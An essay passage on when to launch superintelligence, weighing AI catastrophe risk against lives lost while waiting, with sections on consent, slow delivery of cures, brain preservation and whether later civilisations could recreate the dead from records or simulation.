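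Bostrom's good outcome includes restored health, so the version of the question that assumes good health is the better guide to what people would want from it. About half the respondents to that version would want unlimited life, far more than the reader supposed.

Wanting a long life also doesn't mean being willing to make sacrifices for it. In an international survey by the research institute NIM, large majorities in every country put enjoying life ahead of longevity, and only a minority would make deliberate sacrifices to live longer. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that Americans are more interested in ageing gracefully than in reversing ageing. People who are reluctant to give up pleasures for a longer life may be even more reluctant to risk the life they have.

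An advocate of an early launch could reply that people are confused, and that if they thought clearly they would want long lives and accept large risks to get them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom's critic calls this a kind of paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% chance of death on everyone to give them longer lives.

### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the same critic had already examined the ethics of imposing such risks. Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They would be mad to agree, but Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, risk everyone's life and ask almost nobody.

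Bostrom would say that the passengers have a stronger reason to take the risk than being in a hurry. A fairer version of the story would include a passenger with a failing heart and a hospital across the canal. She might gladly accept the 1% risk, and the others might accept it for her sake. But the driver should still ask them, because their lives are at stake too.

Doctors do not operate on a patient who refuses. Häggström accepts that this rule cannot simply be applied to a technology that affects everyone. If each of eight billion people had a veto, one refusal would stop the launch, and the same rule would have stopped most past technology. Without a veto, some people would face a risk they refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it.

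Accepting one risk does not mean accepting a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI in return for its benefits. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

A vote would also impose the result on a minority, whichever side won. In the opening example of ten people, nine would vote to wait, and the ninety-year-old would die before the launch without having consented to the delay. Her defenders could say that a ban on launching forcibly stops others from developing a cure, which goes beyond declining to help her. Her opponents could answer that she would die of old age, not of the ban, and that nobody owes her a rescue that endangers everyone else. Their argument seems stronger when the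 danger is large, but her loss would be just as great.

A person can use self-interest to work out which launch date would be best for her, but not whether she may impose that date on others. An eighty-year-old who takes an experimental drug with a 20% chance of killing her wrongs nobody. If the drug put her neighbour at the same risk, she would need his agreement. A launch would put eight billion people at risk, and about a quarter of them are under fifteen, too young to agree to it.

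## Whether medicine or brain preservation can cover the wait

A person would lose less by waiting for a safer launch if medicine could keep her alive until then, or if someone could preserve her brain when she died and revive her afterwards.

### How soon a cure would reach patients

A good launch helps a sick person only when a treatment reaches her, which could be years later. Amodei expects the research itself to go quickly. In August 2026 he predicted that AI could make most human diseases curable within five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). In November he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this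 impossible.

Amodei had a financial interest in optimism because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But in another August post, quoted in Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026), he acknowledged that the industry had yet to keep its big promises to benefit the world.

A disease can become curable in principle long before doctors cure anyone. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, mentions that Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Turning such a discovery into a treatment takes more experiments, human trials and regulatory approval. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that drug company executives and medical experts doubt that AI can bypass those steps.

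Trials of a true cure for ageing could be shorter than most because the effect would be so large. About 48 in every 1,000 American eighty-year-olds die within a year, but fewer than one would if they had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. A trial with 2,000 volunteers could detect that difference within months. It could not rule out harms that take ten years to appear, but most eighty-year-olds would have little reason to wait for those results.

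Making a treatment and getting it to patients could take longer than the trials. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten had in the poorest countries. Effective drug combinations for HIV appeared in 1996 and took about twenty years to reach half the people living with the virus. A superintelligence might speed up manufacturing, but hospitals and governments would still have to pay for the treatment and deliver it.

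In the simple timing model, such a lag makes a good launch less valuable but barely changes the best launch date. Suppose the treatment arrives ten years after the launch and people keep dying at 2.5% a year until then. With a 20% risk, life expectancy under an immediate launch falls from 1,120 years to about 880. With 10% safety progress, the best wait grows only from eight months to nine, because the ten-year lag follows the launch whenever it happens.

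With real death rates, a lag before treatment arrives is a reason to want a somewhat earlier launch, as it was for the eighty-year-old with a ten-year lag. The effect is smaller in middle age. A fifty-year-old American who expects treatment at once gains from waiting if the risk is above 3%, but one who expects a ten-year lag gains only if it is above about 7%.

### If medicine cures diseases but people still age

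A cure for most diseases would not give people 1,400 years unless it also stopped ageing. In the American life table, the chance of dying doubles about every eight years from middle age onwards. If medicine prevented half of all deaths at every age, an eighty-year-old would have the death rate of a seventy-two-year-old, and about as many years left. Preventing nine deaths in ten would give her the death rate of someone about 26 years younger, a difference of a little over three doublings, but the rate would still rise as she aged.

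An extra 26 years would be an enormous achievement, but it is far closer to the case in which a good launch leaves people with 60 years to live than to the case in which it leaves them with 1,400. In the 60-year case, the best wait was almost 11 years. So someone who believes Amodei's forecast about disease, but doubts that superintelligence will defeat ageing, has good reason to wait for a safer launch.

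### Longer life without superintelligence

Demographers see little sign that ordinary medicine is about to produce very long lives. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 this century unless medicine slowed ageing itself. Their data end in 2019, so their findings are a better guide to a future in which AI adds little to medicine than to one in which it transforms biology.

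Animal experiments are more encouraging. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* describes work at the Mayo Clinic on senescent cells, which build up with age and cause inflammation. In 2011 researchers removed these cells from mice with a mutation that causes early aging, and the mice stayed vigorous for longer. In 2016 the team did the same with ordinary mice and extended their lives by 20–30%. The same effect in people would extend an 80-year life to 96–104 years, but many treatments that work in mice fail in humans.

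Medical research with existing AI systems could continue even if the development of more powerful ones stopped. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that he offers a false choice between superintelligence and no progress, when more limited AI could bring very large benefits. Bostrom hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up work on ageing, and counts this as another reason to pause late instead of early. But he does not expect death rates to fall quickly, because new treatments need trials and then time to spread. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

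Even the prospect of a breakthrough would change the best launch date. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then choose to wait 50 years to launch, when AI would be much safer. If the death rate also fell by 90%, they would face five years at today's rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, the same risk of dying as in nine and a half years at today's rate. If today's rate is 2.5% a year, about 79% would live to the launch, compared with 29% without the new medicine.

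Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom models several stages of safety progress in detail but treats longer life without superintelligence only as a side case, so in his main tables he effectively gives it zero probability. He later added some remarks on the subject but no estimate.

A small extension of the timing model shows how much the omission matters. Write a for the yearly chance that someone finds a cure for ageing without superintelligence, converted to a continuous rate in the same way as safety progress. Suppose that this cure would also give people 1,400 years, and that they care only about length of life. Once they had it, they would have no selfish reason to risk a launch. A cure that arrives during the wait therefore spares them the whole catastrophe risk p, and the chance of one adds a × p to the yearly benefit of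 waiting. The risk at which they should launch becomes

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + a).

In this formula, the chance of an independent cure has the same effect as extra safety progress. The waits below are the longest people should accept if no cure is found.

| Yearly chance of a cure without superintelligence | Best wait at 20% risk, 10% safety progress | Best wait at 50% risk, 1% safety progress |
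|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | None |
| 1% | 1.4 years | None |
| 2% | 2.0 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 3.8 years | 57 years |

A yearly chance of 2% adds up to about an even chance within 35 years. That is enough to turn one of the cases for launching immediately into a case for waiting more than a decade. The reader's objection is therefore strongest where safety work is slow and medicine offers a better chance of escaping the dilemma than safety research.

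### If death rates change during a pause

Bostrom's side case uses his model of a pause after a capable system exists. He considers two separate changes in the death rate, a fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the pause begins and a doubling to 1 in 20. The table shows the best pause if a capable system is available now, with the safety progress he assumes in that model.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Best pause at 20% risk | At 50% risk | At 95% risk |
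|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as now in the model | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 24.7 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 41.2 years |
| Rises to 5% | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |

Near-immunity to ageing lengthens the pause less than one might expect. At a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, it makes no difference. Safety progress slows sharply after the first 1.3 years, and people in this model also expect life after a good launch to be twice as good. An impatient person would take some risk to reach that better life sooner, even if she were in no danger of dying while she waited. If she also expected no improvement in quality of life, she would gain nothing from a launch.

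Bostrom thinks a dramatic change at this stage is more likely to be for the worse, because dangerous uses of AI could spread faster than new medicine. That is plausible for a pause of a year or two, but over 20 years treatments would have time to reach people.

### What preservation does to a brain

Someone who dies too early for any of this medicine might still benefit if her brain survived. Brain preservation means storing the brain's structure at or near death, by cold or chemical fixation, in the hope of later revival. The best-known form, cryonics, uses cold.

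Whether brain preservation could work depends on how brains store memory. Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. These memories do not need continuous electrical activity, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show none, and the patients wake up with their memories. Character probably depends on the same kind of structure, though scientists know less about how.

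When the heart stops, neurons run out of oxygen and stop firing within seconds, but their connections remain for some time. Over the following minutes and hours, the cells swell, their membranes break down and enzymes begin to digest them. Blood vessels can also become blocked, which makes it harder to get preservatives into the brain. A preservation team therefore has to begin as soon as possible after a doctor declares death.

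Ordinary freezing would badly damage the brain because ice crystals would tear the tissue. In modern cryonics, technicians replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain until it becomes a glass-like solid with little or no ice. They store it in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where chemical change almost stops. The antifreeze is toxic at the necessary strength. It also draws water out of the brain, which shrinks the brain and makes its fine structure hard to inspect. If the procedure begins late, some regions may receive too little antifreeze and freeze anyway.

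Chemical fixation treats the brain with aldehydes, which biologists have long used to prepare tissue for the microscope. These chemicals hold the brain's structure in place by binding its proteins together. Technicians can then add antifreeze more slowly and store the brain in the cold. Researchers who used this combination won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after electron microscopes showed well-preserved connections throughout each brain.

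Fixed brains are also easier to store. They could survive a power cut or an interruption in the supply of liquid nitrogen, and some supporters think they would last indefinitely at the temperature of Arctic permafrost. But fixation rules out simply warming the brain and restarting it, because its proteins can no longer function.

### What revival would require

Nobody has revived a mammal from either kind of preservation. One possible way to revive someone is to repair the brain itself, molecule by molecule, and give it a healthy body. This would need machines far smaller and more precise than any that exist. If the brain had been chemically fixed, the machines would also have to undo a huge number of bonds.

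The other method, often called mind uploading, is to scan the preserved brain and build a working copy of it in a computer. This would require at least a scan detailed enough to capture whatever stores the person's memories and character, an understanding of how that structure produces thought and behaviour, and a computer able to run the copy. Whether the copy would be the same person is a separate question.

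Scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Size is one obstacle, and interpreting the wiring is another. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a nematode worm in 1986 and are still trying to work out how they produce the worm's behaviour.

Research on worms provides a small piece of evidence that memory can survive storage. In 2015 researchers reported that worms trained to respond to a smell still responded to it after deep cooling and rewarming. The Brain Preservation Foundation considers results in such simple animals a primitive confirmation and hopes for confirmation in more complex brains. The next major test would be to read a memory from a preserved mammal brain, which some researchers in the field expect within five years.

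### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Expert opinion is more favourable than the small number of customers might suggest. In a survey published in PLOS ONE in 2025, researchers who work on brain preservation questioned 312 neuroscientists, including some memory specialists. About 70% agreed that the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections are the main basis of long-term memory, but respondents disagreed about which finer details matter.

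The median survey respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in principle extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure. The median estimate for building a working copy of a mind from a well-preserved brain was also about 40%. The first estimate is weaker evidence that a person could be recovered, since recovering one memory is much easier. The median forecast for the first working copy of a human brain was about 2125, a century after the survey.

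Researchers from the same field asked doctors how likely it was that a preserved patient could ever be revived, and the typical answer was 25%. This estimate overlaps with the earlier one, so multiplying them would count many of the same doubts twice. A particular customer's chance of return also depends on how well she is preserved and whether her brain stays safe until revival is possible. If she had a 50% chance of a good preservation and a 60% chance that her brain stayed safe, her overall chance would be 7.5%, even if everyone in the future were willing to revive her and no launch went wrong.

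These are opinions about something no one has done, and doctors and neuroscientists have little direct experience to draw on. Still, the surveys show that many relevant experts consider revival possible, so it is hard to justify giving someone with a well-preserved brain exactly zero chance of returning, though a very low probability is reasonable.

Preservation would help some people much less than others. Someone who dies alone may lie undiscovered for hours, while someone in a hospice can have a preservation team waiting. Dementia destroys connections in the brain before death, and preservation would not restore them. A patient in the early stages might preserve more of her memory by dying sooner, but few legal systems would allow that. So preservation could not always help the people with the most urgent reason to want an early launch.

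### Cost and uptake

Cryonics organisations have preserved several hundred people since the first in 1967, about as many as die worldwide every few minutes. In recent years, prices have ranged from about $28,000 to more than $200,000, and many customers pay through life insurance. Most people in the world cannot afford this, but the price does not explain why so few people in rich countries sign up.

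Far more people say they can imagine choosing brain preservation. The Brain Preservation Foundation cites a 2014 survey in which as many as 22% of Germans could picture doing so at the end of their lives. But the foundation concedes in the same essay that most people would decline even if the procedure were free and had passed scientific tests. Bostrom suggests one reason is that a preserved person drops out of society and may return to one in which she knows nobody.

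Some people also fear what might be done to them after they are preserved. Nectome, an American company that offers chemical fixation, is prepared to cremate a customer's remains if events reach a threshold she has chosen, such as the danger that a malicious AI or government will seize them. This gives some protection against a fate worse than death if the company still exists and notices the danger in time.

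### Preservation as an alternative to haste

Advocates of brain preservation think it weakens the case for an early launch. They argue that people accept enormous risks from AI only because the alternative is certain death, and that if the dying had a good chance of returning later, everyone could take more time over safety. Several of these advocates have a professional stake in preservation. One helped run the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors, and Nectome pays another to write about preservation.

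The best argument made by advocates of brain preservation is about consistency. People who want to hurry expect superintelligence to regrow lost neurons and make old bodies young, so it would be odd for them to be sure it could do nothing with a well-preserved brain. Some advocates think copying such a brain would be easier than reversing ageing in a living body. That is speculative, but anyone with great confidence in future medicine should have at least some confidence in revival.

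A reader of Bostrom's paper made a related point by replacing the chance that AI kills everyone with the chance that cryonics fails. In the now-or-never model, launching AI with a 97% risk of killing everyone gives the average person 42 expected years. A dying woman would gain the same 42 years from cryonics if she had a 3% chance of being revived and living another 1,400 years. She would risk only her money, whereas the launch would risk everyone else's life. Few people find such a chance a good enough reason to sign up for cryonics. If they reject a small chance of a very long life when it costs only money, it is hard to see why they should accept a large risk of death for it.

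Bostrom agrees that progress in preservation would make a later launch better for existing people. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that the technology has been good enough for decades. His doubts are mostly about whether people will use it. Almost nobody does now, and he sees formidable obstacles to changing that, so he expects longevity medicine to win acceptance more easily.

This is a strong answer to the question of when the world should launch. Preserving even 1% of the people who die each year would take about 620,000 procedures a year, roughly a thousand times the number ever carried out. Until something on that scale exists, delay will still deprive nearly everyone who dies of their chance. But it is a weak answer for an individual deciding what is in her own interest. If she has signed up and has a team nearby, her prospects don't depend on whether her neighbours have signed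 up too.

Bostrom's other reply is that civilisation might not survive a long delay. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could be disastrous for everyone now alive, even if humanity eventually recovered. He thinks that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, their interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

Preserved people would be especially exposed, because they could do nothing to protect themselves. If storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, a brain has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, those figures rise to 95% and 90%. Most of the people cryonically frozen before the mid-1970s later thawed, often because the money ran out. Today's organisations are better funded, and fixed brains need less care, but neither has yet been through the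 collapse of a country.

Preservation might also slow AI less than its advocates hope. One advocate points out that the heads of the leading companies are middle-aged and can expect decades more of ordinary life, so they are more likely to be driven by money and power than by fear of death. Offering everyone preservation would remove a respectable argument for speed, but the companies would still compete with one another.

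Brain preservation could, however, change what old people want. An eighty-year-old would otherwise have nothing to gain for herself from a launch after her death. With a well-preserved brain, she could still benefit from that launch if it went well, but she would lose her chance of revival if it killed everyone who might revive her. She would therefore have a selfish reason to want the launch to be safe.

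## How later civilisations might recreate the dead

Almost no one who has died left a preserved brain. Some transhumanists think a later civilisation could recreate these people anyway, from records, inference or simulation. That civilisation would need to find out enough about the dead to try this before anyone could ask whether the results were the same people.

### From Fedorov to Kurzweil

The idea of recreating the dead predates computers. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker born in 1828, wanted humanity to unite in a single project to raise the dead. Young (2013), in *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected*, considers him the most extraordinary example of Russian utopian thinking. His followers published his main work, *Philosophy of the Common Task*, after his death, according to Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection,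 revisited*.

Fedorov wanted each person to see himself as "a son of all the deceased fathers", according to a translation excerpted in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished *voskresenie*, resurrection, from *voskreshenie*, the act of raising someone. Fedorov built his philosophy on *voskreshenie* because he believed Christ had called on people to raise their ancestors themselves.

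According to Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Fedorov suggested collecting the atoms of the dead. But atoms of the same element are interchangeable, and death destroys their arrangement, so later writers focused on recovering information instead.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a person as a pattern that superintelligent archaeologists could infer from a genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of associates. He wrote that they could reconstruct the long dead "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life". The New Atlantis quotes this passage and treats it as preposterous.

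In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler proposed recreating the dead with computing power instead of clues about them. He argued that the universe would end in a collapse, and that a superintelligence could use its energy to simulate every possible human, including everyone who had ever lived. In 1998, astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes such a collapse look unlikely.

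Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, wants to recreate his father Fredric, a composer who died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 58. *When Humans & Machines Merge* (Kushner, 2009) describes the plan. Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. After the singularity, tiny robots would recover DNA from the grave and read memories of Fredric from the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who knew him, and an AI would combine all this material. According to *Ray Kurzweil plans to rebuild his father's body from grave DNA* (2023), Kurzweil has already made a chatbot from his father's letters, essays and compositions.

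CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) describes startups that build chatbots of dead people from their emails, photos and voice recordings. Crosby's *Afraid of the Big Bad AI?* (2026) retells a newspaper story about a son who loaded 17,500 pages of his dead father's work papers into the chatbot Claude and gave it a voice based on old voicemails. These programs imitate how someone wrote and spoke, but recreating that person would require a mind with their memories and point of view.

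Turchin and Chernyakov classify the methods partly by the size of the AI they require. The first superintelligence might revive preserved brains. An AI that used much of the sun's energy might recreate people who left good records. Recreating people who left only scraps of information might require computers spread across a galaxy, and Tipler's plan would need more than a universe like ours could supply. Turchin and Chernyakov think cryonics has the best chance because it makes the fewest assumptions, followed by reconstruction from records.

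### Building a mind from records and DNA

The simplest method recreates one person at a time. Turchin describes a version called model tweaking in *You Only Live Twice*. An AI starts with a general model of a human mind, sets whatever the evidence shows directly, such as the person's sex, and implants memories of documented events. It then compares the model's behaviour with the record and adjusts the model until they match. For example, if a woman answered a letter from her sister in 1998, her model should answer the same letter in much the same way.

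An AI could also predict a person's next message directly from all her earlier ones, as language models already do, without building a model of her mind. This takes a great deal of data. Turchin expects even the tweaked model to be rough, something like a very advanced chatbot.

DNA would help to recreate a person's temperament and abilities. Gwern's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* cites a review of twin studies in which, averaged over thousands of traits, genes accounted for about half of the variation between people and shared family environment for another 17%. But DNA contains no memories of a person's life. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA, and nobody thinks that a twin who dies survives as the other one.

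People who think they have a good chance of being recreated can prepare for it. Turchin and Chernyakov recommend constant audio and video recording, along with self-descriptions such as memoirs, psychological tests and notes on dreams. This material could easily fill tens of terabytes.

The New Atlantis objects that nearly all such records are external. A cinema ticket suggests that someone saw a film, but not what she thought of it, and her emails contain what she wanted other people to read. Gwern's evidence partly answers this, because small clues can reveal a surprising amount about a person. In one study, a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variation in measured intelligence and 9–17% of the variation in the five main personality traits.

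Even perfectly accurate scores on those five traits would do little to help recreate a person. Measured in steps of 1%, five traits allow ten billion combinations, barely enough for everyone alive to have a different one. Two people with the same scores could speak different languages and have no memories in common.

### Rerunning history

A more ambitious proposal would recreate whole populations together. Jacob Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation*, posted on LessWrong in 2012, suggests simulating part of the Earth's history while forcing the simulation to agree with all the surviving evidence. To the extent that it retraced the thoughts and feelings of historical people, he argues, it would bring them back. Turchin's version has these steps:

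1. An AI collects every surviving trace of the past, including archives, videos, buried DNA and scans of preserved brains.
2. It starts a simulation of human history at a date with enough evidence, perhaps the invention of writing or the beginning of the twentieth century.
3. It steers the simulation towards known events. Homer, for instance, has to produce the *Iliad*.
4. When a simulated person dies, it saves the state of her mind.
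5. It starts the saved mind in a new simulation, an afterlife that may at first look like the one her religion promised, and gradually teaches her where she really is.

The half-joking essay *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* describes how simulators could steer a simulation towards one person's actual life. If the simulated person chooses a different college from the one the real person chose, the simulators change some parameters and run the life again. They can also check the simulation against the real person's social media. If the simulated person wrote the same post, word for word and at the same moment, the simulators would seem to have found the right mind.

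Simulators could not expect to reproduce a dead person's post by running simulated minds at random until one wrote it. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so a post of 200 characters carries about 200 bits. If the simulators knew only that the author wrote ordinary English, they would need around 10^60 attempts to match the post by chance. They would have to adjust the simulated mind until it wrote the right words, but the match would then be weaker evidence that they had recreated the author, because many different minds could be adjusted to write the same words for different reasons. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the essay acknowledges that the simulators would need to avoid it.

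Simulating everyone together has an advantage, because one piece of evidence can bear on many minds. In Turchin's example, a town has a tower, so every inhabitant must have known about it and somebody must have built it. Simulating one person's life also means simulating the people around her, so saving only her would be wasteful.

However, a letter that carries 10,000 bits of information can determine at most 10,000 bits about the past, no matter how many people it mentions. A larger simulation makes better use of the evidence, but it also requires reproducing many more minds accurately.

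### Generating every possible mind

If there isn't enough evidence to reconstruct a dead person, a civilisation could run every possible human mind, one of which would match that person exactly. Turchin and Chernyakov cite Tipler's upper limit of 10 to the power of 10^70 possible humans, and accept that the visible universe doesn't have the computing power to run them all.

Even a modest number of unknowns would make it infeasible to try every possible mind, because each unanswered yes-or-no question, or missing bit, doubles the number of candidates. With *n* missing bits there are 2^*n* minds to try, and with 266 there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe.

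A random sample would take far fewer resources. The writer Paul Almond (2006) imagined a technician who has lost the file of someone's brain scan. He fills a new file with ones and zeros from a quantum device and runs the result. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result occurs in some branch of reality, so in one branch the new file is identical to the lost scan.

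In nearly every other branch, the technician gets gibberish. Turchin worries more about the files that almost work, since for every correct mind there would be a vast number of damaged ones, many of them probably suffering. Others would be people who could never have existed, with skills they had never practised and memories that contradict each other. He would therefore start with a working model of a human mind, add everything known from records, and leave only the gaps to chance. He would also make the random choices in a simulation of the person's life, rather than in the finished mind, so that the memories fit together.

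This still leaves each real person in only a tiny share of the branches. Turchin's answer is cooperation between worlds that can't communicate. Suppose Bob wants to bring back his friend John but can't remember whether John's surname was Smith or Simpson, so he tosses a quantum coin to decide. If John was really Smith, the right man returns in only half of the branches. But suppose that in another world, identical except that John's surname was Simpson, another Bob also tosses a coin. Smith, who died in one world, then returns in half of the branches of both. The same is true of Simpson, so neither has lost anything overall.

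The method works only if the simulators randomly select each possibility as often as it really occurs. If nine out of ten such friends were Smiths, simulators who tossed a fair coin would recreate too few Smiths and too many Simpsons. To weight the coin correctly, they would have to know how common each kind of life was across all the worlds. The method also assumes that the other worlds exist and that people there make the same choice. Even if all this holds, Bob never learns whether the person recreated for him is his own friend.

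### How much information is missing

The chance of recreating a dead person depends on how much information distinguishes them from other people and how much of that information survives. Anders Sandberg, who has studied how to emulate brains on computers, made the best-known estimate in *How many persons can there be* (2012).

He assumes a brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections. Recording whether each connection is strong or weak takes 10^15 bits. Recording which neurons are connected takes about 2.3 × 10^16 bits, because the 10^15 connections have to be picked out from 5 × 10^21 possible pairs.

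Sandberg then supposes that two brains would be the same person if 90% of their connections matched. That reduces the requirement only to 2 × 10^16 bits. By the same method, letting half of the connections differ would still require about 10^16 bits.

Living people reveal information far more slowly than that. Speech carries a few bits a second. Even if a person's twitches and pauses revealed 10,000 new bits a second about her mind, an observer would need more than 63,000 years to collect enough. Filming her whole life would not solve the problem, because most of each frame would show her surroundings. Recording everything she saw and heard would not solve it either, because two brains can react differently to the same experience.

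Gwern replies that people are much more alike than this counting suggests. Sandberg's method allows for almost any wiring, but human brains all have to support sight, walking and language. Someone who had mapped one brain thoroughly might need to know only how another differed from it. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that people retain one or two billion bits over a lifetime, which would fit on a memory stick. Gwern adds that patients often recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half the brain.

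The table compares these estimates with what a person might leave behind. The figures for text assume one bit per character.

| Information | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Five personality traits, in steps of 1% | 33 |
| 17,500 pages of text | 30 million |
| Differences between one person's genome and a standard one | 160 million |
| Memories retained over a lifetime, from Landauer's tests | 1–2 billion |
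| Everything a person could type in 80 years of waking hours | 17 billion |
| One bit for each connection in a brain | 1,000 trillion |
| Which neurons are connected, with a tenth of connections free to differ | 20,000 trillion |
| Everything the senses take in over 80 years | 500,000 trillion |

If Sandberg's estimate is right, no diary could hold nearly enough information to recreate its writer, and Gwern accepts that an estimate of that size would imply this. On Landauer's estimate, someone who wrote about herself constantly might leave a large part of what matters. Both estimates are probably wrong, because Sandberg counts a great deal of wiring that doesn't distinguish one person from another, and Landauer measured only consciously learned material, which leaves out most of a person's habits, skills and emotional reactions. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two, which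 differ by a factor of at least ten million.

Even the low estimate leaves an enormous number of minds that fit the same records. Suppose that a billion independent bits distinguish a woman from everyone else, and that her records determine 99.9% of them. The remaining million bits allow 2^1,000,000 different minds, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The father in Chicago left about 30 million bits, or 3% of a billion, in his filing cabinets, and most of that was about his work.

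### Chaos and erased traces

Chaos makes the missing information harder to infer. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Cannell replies that the simulators would be reconstructing the past, not predicting the future, so they could use what they know about later events to correct the simulation.

Meteorologists already reconstruct past weather in a similar way, by rerunning models and correcting them with old barometer readings. This works better where there were more weather stations, and simulations of people would likewise be more accurate where there was more evidence. Each recorded event would be used to correct the simulated life, but the simulation could drift from the real life in between.

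Suppose a woman made one yes-or-no choice a day that affected her later character and left no trace, such as whether to forgive someone. Over 80 years she would make 29,200 of these choices. They allow about 10^8,790 different lives, all consistent with the same diaries and photographs.

The past might be recoverable in principle. As far as physicists know, the basic laws of physics never destroy information, so a complete description of the present would determine the past. Cannell agrees that this would require impractical amounts of data, including the state of every atom on Earth and every photon that has left it. Light that left in 1700 is now more than 300 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it.

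One commenter on his post suggested building a giant telescope to collect the faint light that interstellar dust had scattered back towards us. But even a perfect telescope would show only what was visible from the sky, not the inside of a house, let alone a brain.

The longer ago people died, the harder they are to recreate. A farm labourer who died in 1700 may have left a line each in a baptism and a burial register, and some bones. Isaac Newton left millions of words, but The New Atlantis asks how anyone would simulate his mother. Someone who dies now in a rich country may leave decades of messages, photographs, purchases, location data and medical tests, along with friends who can still describe her.

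Turchin and Chernyakov expect a simulation of history to give good results for people who died in the twenty-first century, but think uncertainty grows exponentially the further back a person died. Older generations would leave some indirect evidence through their effects on people whose lives were better recorded. For example, a grandmother who never used a computer may have shaped how her grandson writes. But he also had teachers and friends, and his emails do not show which of his habits came from her.

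How well a person could be recreated depends less on when they died than on what records they left. A subsistence farmer who dies this year may leave little more than the labourer did. Records also have to survive until somebody can use them, and many people's messages will disappear when a company closes their accounts.

### Does exact detail matter?

Cannell thought Sandberg's estimate set too high a standard. In his view, identity is a matter of degree, and a recreation can partly succeed. This is plausible for many details, since people forget most of their lunches and conversations and remain themselves. A recreated person could do without those memories too.

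He also argues that the inner voice, the stream of sentences people say to themselves, contains some of the most important information about a mind and takes little space to store. But people speak only a fraction of those sentences aloud, so most of that information leaves no record.

The surviving evidence may also omit what matters most about a person. Suppose a woman stopped loving her husband at forty and never told anyone. Her letters remain affectionate and her diary doesn't mention it. This evidence fits a woman who loved him until she died at least as well, so simulators could make a much larger error than getting her lunch wrong and have no way to discover it.

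Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish "immortality-for-others", which satisfies the people who miss someone, from "immortality-for-self", which would give the dead person what she wanted. The first is much easier to achieve, and it becomes easier as people forget her. A great-grandson who has seen two photographs of her would accept almost any kind old woman who looked like her, so his satisfaction is no evidence that she has returned.

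### Why posthumans might do it

Posthumans (descendants or successors with abilities far beyond ours) would also have to want to bring back the dead. The most obvious motive is love. Kurzweil wants his father back, and many people who survived until a good launch would want their parents, partners and children back. Turchin thinks this wish would spread back through the generations, because a recreated mother would miss her own mother, who would miss hers, until everyone who had ever lived was included. Each step would be harder, though, because there would be far less evidence about a great-grandmother than about a mother.

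Fedorov thought the living owe their lives to people who died, often young and after much suffering, and that justice requires them to repay this debt by recreating the dead if they can. This reason would also apply to people whom nobody remembers. It holds only if the recreated people are the same people who are owed the debt.

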